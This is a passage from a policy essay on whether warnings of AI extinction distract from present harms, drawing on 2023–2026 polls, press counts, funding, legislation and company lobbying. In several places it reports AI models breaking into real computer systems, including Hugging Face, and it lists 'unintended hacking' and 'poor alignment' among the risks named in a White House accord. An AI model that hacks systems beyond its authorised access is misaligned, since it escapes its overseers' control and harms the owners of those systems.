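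Sisco and colleagues' distinction between worry and attention matters a lot for the dispute about AI, because Hoes and Gilardi measured something close to worry, while critics who call extinction a distraction usually mean attention. If AI resembles the pandemic, both sides could be right, because people would remain concerned about discrimination but read and talk about it less. A politician who judges what voters want by what they talk about might then neglect discrimination, although polls would show that concern about it had not changed.

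The comparison has limits. The pandemic closed schools and killed people whom respondents knew, whereas a warning about 2036 doesn't change most people's daily lives, so it should take up less attention. On the other hand, climate change and a virus are separate problems with separate specialists, while extinction and biased hiring software both come under "AI" and compete for the same technology reporters and the same space in the news.

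### Which warnings make people want to act

People can also worry about AI without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They are campaigners, some at the Seismic Foundation, who want the public to press for rules against AI's risks, including extinction, so they had reason to hope that messages about extinction would work well.

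It came last in a survey of 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025. The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and the least compelling of four messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly, which was the weakness of the ratings in the headline experiments.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People most often chose inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling themes, and existential risk had the lowest score overall. It ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

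Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The last fits the results best, since a parent can easily picture a child in trouble. But the test did not distinguish between these explanations, and it used only three messages per theme, which is a small sample. One badly received message, about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health.

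The result counts against one form of the diversion claim, because talk of extinction is unlikely to draw many people away from campaigns about jobs if it leaves most of them unmoved. People respond more to harms they can imagine happening to their own families. They don't simply put present harms ahead of future ones, since inequality did badly too. Someone wrongly refused a benefit by an algorithm may have as much trouble getting strangers to act as someone who fears extinction.

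A context sceptic might also dislike the campaigners' proposal to build on the result by using worries about jobs and children to create public demand for measures against AI's risks in general. This could bring present harms more publicity than they have ever had, but it could also lead to a law about the most advanced models that does nothing for a clerk who has lost her job. The test doesn't show which is more likely. Trippenbach and colleagues also ran it almost a year before Coxon and Hubinger's warnings, and a statement from inside a company may move people more than an anonymous sentence in a survey.

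### What the press has covered

Critics often blame newspapers and television for giving extinction too much room. Researchers can test part of this claim by measuring coverage, but *Method, Mind, and Morality (2026)* notes that relatively few large studies have examined how people discuss AI. It cites an older study by Fast and Horvitz, which found growing concern about losing control of AI in 30 years of New York Times coverage, and growing hope about uses such as health care. So the press was writing about loss of control long before ChatGPT.

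The broadest recent count of AI harms in news coverage spans 27 countries from January 2022 to October 2024, a period that includes the pause letter, the statement on extinction and the British summit. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used an OpenAI model to sort the harms in 16,312 English-language articles into categories, and an article could fall into more than one. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 per cent of articles, legal and rights-related risks in 32.9 per cent, and societal risks, mainly economic harm and the use of AI for deception, in 50.6 per cent. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13 per cent, nearly twice the share for existential risks.

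These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that extinction took over the news. Environmental risks, though, appeared in only 1.9 per cent of articles, about a quarter as many as existential risk. That gives some support to Bender's complaint that companies distract people from environmental destruction, but it doesn't show that attention to extinction caused the low coverage.

The count has weaknesses. The model often disagreed with human readers, and Allaham and colleagues left out half of their twelve categories because it sorted them too unreliably. They could not retrieve most articles, many of which were behind paywalls. A passing mention counted as much as a front-page story. Ball's main objection concerned whom television presenters invite, which a count of articles doesn't measure.

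The same researchers got an apparently different result from a smaller sample. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted articles from six countries using the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. In the United States, 20 per cent of articles covered "AI system safety, failures and limitations", almost the same share as covered discrimination and toxic content. But that category includes ordinary malfunctions as well as extinction. Within it, left-leaning outlets tended to write about chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break, and right-leaning outlets about machines that annihilate humankind. The leading categories were again social and economic harm, at 37.3 per cent, and misuse, at 31.1 per cent.

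Newspaper articles on AI catastrophe need not take space from present harms, because total coverage of AI can grow. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, found that articles mentioning both AI and risk rose from 0.31 per cent of the Wall Street Journal's output in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025, with the sharpest increase after 2022. This roughly 25-fold increase left plenty of room to cover several of AI's dangers at once, and any news it displaced was mostly about other subjects.

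Shen also sorted the paper's recurring themes into the MIT categories. Privacy, misinformation, misuse, and social and economic harm all had a steady presence, while system safety and discrimination did not. But articles about safety may well have been counted under other headings. When coverage in the "misinformation" category peaked, the stories were mostly about AI policy, including the companies' voluntary safety commitments.

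Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to identify the moral of 8,924 news articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. The morals of North American articles were cautionary much more often than those from the other regions, but this was largely because North American news is gloomier in general. About 33 per cent of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 41 per cent of those on other subjects. The words that distinguished the North American morals included "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", which are closer to what context sceptics say than to warnings about superintelligence.

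All of these counts stop before September 2026. They show that extinction did not dominate coverage in the first wave of alarm, but Coxon's posts and Amodei's essay produced a much bigger wave. Its effect on other AI news is still unknown.

### What Americans told pollsters

Fear of extinction was common before that second wave. SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of the 1,770 adults surveyed by the polling company YouGov in October 2025 thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Eight days after Coxon resigned, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a higher figure. But asking how likely something is differs from asking whether people fear it, so the gap doesn't show a ten-point rise.

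Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys on general attitudes to AI. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the majority depended heavily on the answers offered. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37 per cent of people chose it, while 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned.

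YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a safer comparison because it tracks the same worry over time. In 2023, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives. The alarm seems to have spread mainly among liberals, who might be expected to sympathise with critics such as Gebru. Their other concerns are therefore the most at risk if alarm displaces them, but liberals should also show the effect if worry spreads from one danger to another.

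The polls don't show which of these is right, but they do show that worry about other harms persisted after the events of September. Three weeks after Coxon's posts, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, added that they were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. Jobs were a leading concern in August, when *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) described Pew's findings. They were a leading concern again in September, when CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

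None of these polls included the same question about discrimination, surveillance or job losses just before and just after 8 September, so they can rule out a collapse in concern about present harms but not a modest fall or rise. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in late September 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, but "the risks of AI" could mean extinction, unemployment or both.

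### Searches and followers

The December 2023 study that both Häggström and Swoboda et al. cite combined five kinds of evidence, each of which its author considered weak on its own. The author works in AI governance, closer to those who worry about extinction than to their critics.

One strand of evidence was policy, chiefly President Biden's executive order, and another was the number of Google searches. Searches for most of the critics and their organisations were at least as high after the spring of 2023 as before it. The author then used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from the general boom in interest in AI. For most topics, the estimated effect was too small to distinguish from zero. When searches about extinction rose, searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, also rose, while searches for copyright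 fell.

The author set the copyright result aside because people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. The estimate for "AI ethics" is harder to set aside. It was also negative and just distinguishable from zero, though very small. The model also depends on the assumption that no outside event affects interest in both extinction and the other topic, which is unlikely because a single news story often mentions several dangers.

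The study's third line of evidence was follower counts on X (formerly Twitter). Prominent critics gained followers faster during and after the alarm, and three, including Bender, saw sudden jumps. But this may reflect interest in the dispute over whether extinction is a distraction more than concern about AI's social harms. The dispute itself makes the critics better known, and someone can follow Bender for her jokes about superintelligence without learning anything about wrongful arrests.

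The author had good reason to be sceptical of the comparison with environmentalism, where few people complain that climate change distracts from overfishing or habitat loss. Most environmentalists believe in both the present damage and the future danger, so they have little to argue about, whereas many critics of AI think the danger of extinction is imaginary.

Trippenbach and colleagues extend the search figures to late 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, despite the pause letter, the statement on extinction and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots. These figures suggest that a present harm did more to interest the public in rules for AI than three years of warnings. They also suggest that alarm about extinction was too weak among ordinary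 searchers before September 2026 to divert much attention from other issues.

### Who gets the money

The 2023 study also found that the Ford Foundation had increased its grants to two groups that work on AI's present harms. In 2021 the foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Its support for Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million to efforts focused on AI's present harms.

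These grants show little more than that alarm did not immediately cut off funding. Foundations take months to decide, so Ford may have settled on its August grants before the statement on extinction appeared. The figures also come from organisations led by some of the best-known critics. A small charity that helps people appeal against automated benefit decisions might have had much more trouble raising money.

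*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) reports that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, directed more than $270 million to safety-focused AI research between 2016 and 2023. The money came mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. OpenAI, then a non-profit, received $30 million of it.

Open Philanthropy's $270 million and the ten foundations' $200 million are not comparable. Open Philanthropy's figure works out at about $34 million a year. The foundations gave no timetable, and theirs would come to $40 million a year over five years or $20 million over ten, so either side could be spending more each year. Open Philanthropy had already directed its money to research, while the foundations had only promised theirs. Neither figure includes spending by governments, universities or the AI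 companies' own safety teams. A proper comparison would also need a rule for grants that serve both purposes, such as a grant to independent auditors who test models for bias and for dangerous abilities.

Unlike the funding totals, the history of Open Philanthropy includes an account of alarm changing a funder's mind. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who later ran the foundation, declined to recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of superintelligence. Open Philanthropy reversed that decision in 2015 and made AI safety a priority. Karnofsky explained that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had helped to change his view. The book and the letter therefore helped move money towards work on catastrophic risk, and by 2023 the amount was large.

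Taillandier and colleagues' interviews suggest that this money competed with work on global poverty, rather than with the work on biased algorithms that most versions of the diversion claim are about. Effective altruists rank causes by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and their lists consisted mainly of global poverty, animal suffering and extinction. Many of their organisations have shifted their focus from poverty to AI in recent years. One researcher told the interviewers that counting "astronomical" numbers of future people had "weighed against the malaria and deworming agenda". Srinivasan's sarcastic question about malaria nets therefore fits this evidence better than the complaint about bias does. A change of focus doesn't prove that malaria charities received less, since a growing movement can give more to both. But donors who rank causes and give to the top of the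 list are choosing between them, which participants in the headline experiments never had to do.

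## What alarm does to laws and public bodies, and who gains

Legislators' time and ministers' budgets are limited, so diversion should be easier to see in government than in opinion polls. If alarm about catastrophe takes attention from present harms, governments should make less progress on rules about those harms while they are alarmed, and more when the alarm fades. Governments have been through both phases since 2023, but the comparison is rough because elections, lobbying and scandals also changed what they did.

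### 2023 and 2024, when governments were alarmed

Alarm clearly shaped the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A week earlier the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had quoted the statement on extinction in a speech about AI. On the first day, three discussion groups dealt with misuse of the most advanced models, unpredictable leaps in their abilities, and loss of control. A fourth discussed the models' effects on society, including bias, disrupted elections and inequality. In their declaration, 28 countries and the European Union likewise warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and dealt more briefly with fairness, privacy and bias.

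The summit's practical results nearly all concerned advanced models. Several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, and Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to do the testing. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, objected to this emphasis in a speech in London. If an old man loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, is that not existential for him? According to Fortune (2024), critics called the summit "worthy but toothless", and some participants wrote an open letter complaining about the companies' outsize role and asking for enforceable rules.

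British spending looks even more lopsided. The government gave £100 million to the taskforce that became the institute. In February 2024 it announced £10 million to help all the country's existing regulators prepare for AI, even though those regulators would have to deal with a biased hiring program or an unfair insurance quote. This is better evidence of diversion than anything in the foundations' grants, because one government set both sums. But ministers had decided against a new AI law before the alarm reached them. In their white paper of March 2023, which they must have drafted mostly before that month's pause letter, they left AI to existing regulators with existing powers. Those regulators might well have received very little even without the alarm.

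President Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed two days before the summit opened, dealt with both kinds of risk. It required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Biden also wrote in the order, published on govinfo, that irresponsible uses of AI had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities". He told agencies to act against discrimination by software that landlords, employers and benefits offices use.

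Alarm about catastrophe doesn't seem to have displaced other concerns in Biden's executive order on AI, although its firmest new duty on companies concerned advanced models, while much of its section on civil rights asked agencies for guidance. The work on discrimination grew from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Alondra Nelson's office had published in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Biden was evidently worried about both present and future dangers. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had been alarmed by fake images of himself, by voice cloning and by a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI.

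California offers a closer test, because its legislators considered bills on both subjects in one session. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI, many of them about deepfakes and other present harms, and vetoed SB 1047, the main bill on catastrophic risk. The diversion claim predicts the opposite. However, AB 2930, a bill against discrimination by automated decisions, failed that August. It closely resembles the hiring bill that ran out of time in the invented case of the parliamentary committee.

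Lack of time was not the bill's main problem. Business groups lobbied against it throughout, and its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, withdrew it after amendments had narrowed it to employment. An earlier version had died in committee in May 2023, twelve days before the statement on extinction appeared, and a later one stalled in 2025. Business opposition explains these failures in three successive years better than talk of extinction does, because the level of alarm was very different each year.

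### 2025, when the alarm went out of fashion

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025 (PPC Land, 2026). Republicans had promised this in their platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The revocation ended both the duty to report on advanced models and the instructions on discrimination.

Three weeks later France held the next big summit in Paris. The organisers called it the AI Action Summit and gave more room to jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the audience he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Anthropic's *Statement from Dario Amodei on the Paris AI Action Summit* welcomed the meeting but asked for "greater focus and urgency" on several subjects, including the risks of AI.

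The agenda did move towards present concerns once catastrophe lost prominence, as the diversion claim predicts, but the move produced few obligations. About 60 countries signed a non-binding statement in favour of "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. On the last day of the summit, the European Commission announced that it was dropping its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation, saying it saw no prospect of agreement among the EU's institutions.

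On 14 February, the same week, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". When the government founded the institute in 2023, it included biased output among the social effects the institute would study. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how AI affects people and society, objected to the exclusion.

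Context sceptics can fairly cite this as a case of a public body dropping work on bias, a present harm, to concentrate on severe risks. But ministers dropped that work while they were moving away from talk of extinction, and fraud and child abuse are present harms too. The announcement did not explain what was wrong with studying bias. Its mention of freedom of speech suggests that ministers wanted to avoid American accusations of censorship, but that is a guess.

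American officials treated safety and fairness as parts of the same unwelcome agenda. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had sent its research partners new instructions that dropped references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". In July the federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the institute's guide to managing AI risks. The plan still included testing advanced models for national security risks and stopping people from ordering dangerous DNA. Officials also remained concerned about bias, but they now meant political bias. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) describes an order issued with the plan that lets agencies buy only language models that prioritize accuracy,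 objectivity and "ideological neutrality".

New laws did address some present harms in 2025. In May Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and required websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. In October Newsom signed a law requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. Both parties support action on non-consensual sexual images and teenage suicide, but not on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado passed the first broad state law on such discrimination in 2024, and in August 2025 its legislators postponed its start by five months.

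Rules on present harms made mixed progress at best in 2025, and those on discrimination did poorly, even though alarm about AI catastrophe had quieted. If alarm had been the main obstacle, these rules should have done well. Alarm may still have had a smaller effect. Governments that wanted faster growth and a lead over China cut rules on both present harms and catastrophe, and a political change that large could easily hide it. But the year's results show that quieting the alarm is not enough to get a law on automated hiring passed.

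### Since the second wave of alarm

Trump had begun to take severe risks more seriously even before September 2026. On 2 June he signed an order that responded partly to fears of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that he asked developers for a month of early access to their most advanced models, down from 90 days in a previous draft. PPC Land compares this voluntary review with the Biden order that Trump had revoked 17 months earlier. PPC Land's list of the new order's other main parts includes cybersecurity and hiring, but not discrimination. Trump's order thus addressed concern about advanced models without the civil rights measures that Biden's had included.

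The September wave produced a similar result. On 29 September senior executives of six companies went to the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and an agreement to meet regularly. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the deadlines that the companies accepted in December. Sorted by the risks they name, the commitments are:

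| Commitment | Risks named | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models during training and use | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, poor alignment, unintended hacking | Timetable by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team to check the controls | No others | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor to assess the controls | No others | Hire by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
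| Independent board committee to oversee all this | No others | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |
| Regular meetings between companies | AI safety in general | None |

The accord leaves out discrimination, fraud, lost jobs, surveillance and harm to children. An auditor could stretch "alignment" to cover a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager, but no company has to let its auditor do so. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the American communications regulator, argues more broadly in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves the companies free to decide how much oversight they will have and of what.

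Talk of extinction is not the only cause of this. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the accord Washington's response to a run of safety failures. Mascellino links the clause on hacking to incidents disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, in which models broke into real computer systems. That clause therefore addresses a present harm as well as a possible catastrophe. Trump had spent his first year removing rules on discrimination, so he probably would not have offered an accord on it even if Coxon had kept quiet.

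State governments, meanwhile, sued over other harms. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in eight state courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. All the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that its protections for young users are better than those of many competitors. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

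These suits came five weeks after Coxon's posts, when alarm about extinction was at its height, so the alarm evidently didn't stop officials from acting on present harms. It didn't prompt them to start either, since Florida had already sued in June and the states were following a strategy that had worked against social media. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, connects the suits to an $18 billion settlement with Meta over children's safety. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* puts Meta's losses to the same strategy at only $942 million, perhaps because it counts different cases, but either sum would encourage a prosecutor. The states did make some use of the newer fear. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they accused OpenAI of giving life to "cyberhacking agents"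 as well as hurting children.

In November a group of nonprofits, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, went further and sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a San Francisco court to block the development of more advanced models. Their case relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, Claims Journal reported that month. The suit owes a great deal to the alarm, since it uses those warnings as evidence. Public Citizen's earlier campaigns included one against political deepfakes. A sceptic might say the group is moving staff time from present harms to extinction, while a defender might say it has found a new way to challenge the same companies. The group's budget would help to show which view is right.

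The September alarm cannot have caused Europe's most recent change, an EU ban on apps that use AI to undress people in photographs and on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, but legislators had already passed it as part of the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU's AI Act that came into force in July, as the National Law Review reported at the time. The ban followed an outcry early in the year, when users of Musk's chatbot Grok were producing sexualised pictures of women and children.

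The same amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, lending and public benefits, to December 2027 and August 2028. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Companies and several governments had also pressed for lighter rules to help Europe compete. The amendment therefore banned one present harm while delaying protection against several others by a year or more. The pressure for these changes came from a scandal and a wish for economic growth, and had little to do with extinction.

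### What the companies gain

Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that alarm about AI catastrophe serves tech executives' interests as well as diverting attention from existing harms. She wrote the article for The Intercept two days after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown. She declines to guess whether the executives believe what they say, but argues that warnings of extinction give them "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the damage that AI already does. She also expects the people who profit from AI to profit from investment in AI safety.

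Her evidence is mostly the timing of the warnings, which came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms. But Coxon's resignation had started that week's argument, and he had no shares to protect. According to Fortune (2026), laboratories had been asking for government help with a slowdown since July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Several of the same executives had also signed the statement on extinction in 2023, when data centres were not yet a national issue. If they hoped to divert attention in 2026, they largely failed, because opposition to data centres was still strong in the November elections.

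The financial gains are uncertain too. Lennard herself notes that AI shares fell during the week of the warnings. Basu reports that Anthropic, which was then preparing for its stock market launch, warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". American securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks, and shareholders can sue those that don't, so the warning need not be a boast about the technology's power, though it looks like one. The prospectus does show that a warning of extinction need not frighten investors away, but it isn't evidence that the warning attracted them.

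The best test of whether alarm serves the companies is what they have asked legislators to do. If it helps them by producing rules that burden smaller rivals, we would expect them to support laws on catastrophic risk. Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023 fits this well. He proposed that the government license the most powerful models, and a licence is easier for a rich company to get than for a new one. Companies also offered to regulate themselves in statements at the time. One statement in the AI Impacts (2023) collection proposed voluntary commitments on testing, labelling the origin of content and "trust and safety" before new laws took full effect.

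California's SB 1047 tested such promises in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take precautions against mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is milder. Developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to the state and may not punish whistleblowers, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety plans. That year Congress also considered *pre-emption*, in which federal law overrides state law. The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI rules, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

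| Company | Did its chief executive sign the 2023 statement? | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Overriding state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Opposed it | Asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Asked the White House for relief from state laws |
| Anthropic | Yes | Asked for a weaker bill, then told Newsom its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Endorsed it | Opposed the ten-year ban |
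| Meta | No | Opposed it | Called it a positive step after Newsom signed it | Lobbied for the ten-year ban, according to the *Financial Times* |

Google's position is similar to OpenAI's. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, signed the statement on extinction, but the company opposed SB 1047 and asked for federal rules to replace state ones.

OpenAI's record better fits the version of the interest claim in which a company gains a reputation for responsibility from general warnings and avoids the burden of specific rules. It does not fit the theory that OpenAI wanted regulation to protect it from competitors. SB 1047 exempted nearly all small firms, so it would have done little to protect OpenAI from them, but OpenAI opposed the bill even though it applied equally to its largest rivals. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle risks to national security. By May 2025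 the federal government had lost interest, and Altman told the Senate that requiring official approval before the release of a model would be "disastrous".

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic gains from alarm. It supported SB 53 and gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates in favour of AI safeguards. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund a rival group that wants lighter rules. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The revenue threshold in SB 53 is evidence against that, since it puts the heaviest duties on Anthropic and companies of its size. But Anthropic had already promised to do much of what SB 53 requires, so the law changed little for it and made competitors catch up. Rules on open models would help it more,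 because it sells access to its models while Meta and many Chinese developers have given theirs away.

After the second wave of alarm, the laboratories asked for rules that would bind all of them. Experts cited by Fortune say no company can slow down alone without losing ground to less careful rivals. Such rules would help any company that wanted to be careful, and would also relieve a leading company of the cost of staying ahead. But the accord created no legal duties, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, Mascellino reports. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks congratulated the companies on accepting responsibility.

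The biggest winners were therefore companies that did not want binding rules. They could point to auditors and board committees they had chosen as proof that a law was unnecessary. The Bletchley summit had ended similarly, with voluntary promises about testing. Politicians chose the voluntary route both times, and in 2026 they did so against the advice of the executive who had raised the alarm most loudly.

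The companies' interests could do most damage to work on present harms through federal pre-emption of state laws. Most state AI laws are about matters such as deepfakes, chatbots and automated decisions, not extinction. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination by name, and asked his advisers to draft a national law to override such measures. The White House (2026) has since proposed a national framework, which Congress had not enacted by July. If Congress eventually passed strict tests for the most advanced models and, in exchange for industry support, cancelled the states' rules on everything else, alarm would have badly set back work on present harms, even if the tests were excellent. This has not happened, but such a deal is a more plausible way for alarm to divert attention from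 present harms than a loss of public concern about them.

### The distraction argument in other hands

People who want fewer rules have also called the alarm a distraction. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who then ran Meta's public policy, argued around the time of the Bletchley summit that speculation about the distant future should not crowd out nearer problems. His argument resembles Gebru's and Jecker's. Meta later opposed SB 1047, which was about catastrophe, but Clegg also disliked some remedies for present harms. In May 2025, a few months after leaving the company, he said that making developers ask artists for permission to use their work would "basically kill the AI industry in this country overnight". Almost every context sceptic lists displaced and unpaid artists among the people AI harms now.

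Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, told the *Guardian* before the same summit that doomsday scenarios could distract politicians from immediate dangers, and he named mass-produced misinformation as a serious one. He also thought researchers should go on studying existential risk. He too has an interest, because his company competes with OpenAI and would suffer from expensive licences, but he was asking politicians to look at another danger rather than to stop scrutinising AI.

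Officials in Trump's administration have used the interest claim more than the diversion claim. Vance warned in Paris that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the public or the company will benefit. This is good advice that Gebru could also have given. The administration then applied it to almost every rule. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster citing Politico, reported that Sacks called Trump in 2026 to warn that the order on early access to models would slow innovation and help China. Around the same time, Sacks wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America" and complained about state legislatures and "woke" politicians. Many of the state laws he disliked dealt with the harms that alarm is said to distract people from.

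Conservative commentators vary more than this suggests. *AI Doomsday Warnings Distract from More Imminent AI Concerns* (Welborn, 2026) presents an essay by Daniel Nuccio of the Brownstone Institute, a group best known for opposing COVID-19 restrictions. Nuccio complains that people who tell the public to fear AI seldom explain what there is to fear, or even what "AI" means. Bender and Luccioni make the same complaint from the left, and people can make it without opposing regulation.

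The diversion claim can be true even if some people who make it want to avoid regulation. How they respond to bills on present harms can help show whether they are worried about those harms or only tired of hearing about catastrophe. Gebru and her colleagues asked for companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. Sacks and Clegg opposed rules of roughly that kind.

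### What a motive can show

A company that profits from saying its product is dangerous may still be right, just as a fire alarm salesman may be right that a house has bad wiring. Someone has to inspect the wiring to find out. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to treat a belief's origin as proof that it is false.

A speaker's motive affects how much a listener should learn from a warning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI is as dangerous as an executive says. An executive with nothing to gain might give the warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 30 per cent of the time if it were not. The warning is then three times as likely if the danger is real, so the listener should raise the estimate from 10 to 25 per cent. If the warning is good for business, the 30 per cent might instead be 80 per cent,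 and the estimate should rise only to about 11 per cent.

It doesn't fall below 10 per cent in either case. A profitable warning is weak evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence of safety, so a critic is wrong to conclude that a warning is false because the people giving it gain by it. The listener would also have to count losses. A warning that lowers a company's share price or turns up in a lawsuit against it, as the executives' warnings did in San Francisco, deserves more weight than one that does the company no harm. The calculation also matters less as other evidence comes in, because anyone who can read independent test results has little need to guess at Amodei's motives.

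Motives matter more in deciding how to write the rules. An executive with a stake in the outcome may be right about the danger and still propose thresholds that suit one company, or an audit that leaves out its worst product. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. Even a legislator who fully accepted the warnings would have good reason to let someone outside the company choose the auditor and decide what the audit covers.

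## How much social context work on catastrophic risk already contains

Defenders of alarm reject the claim that work on catastrophic risk omits social context, saying it already takes companies, governments and the public into account. Almost every report on AI safety mentions society somewhere, so whether the defenders are right depends on what counts as taking these groups into account.

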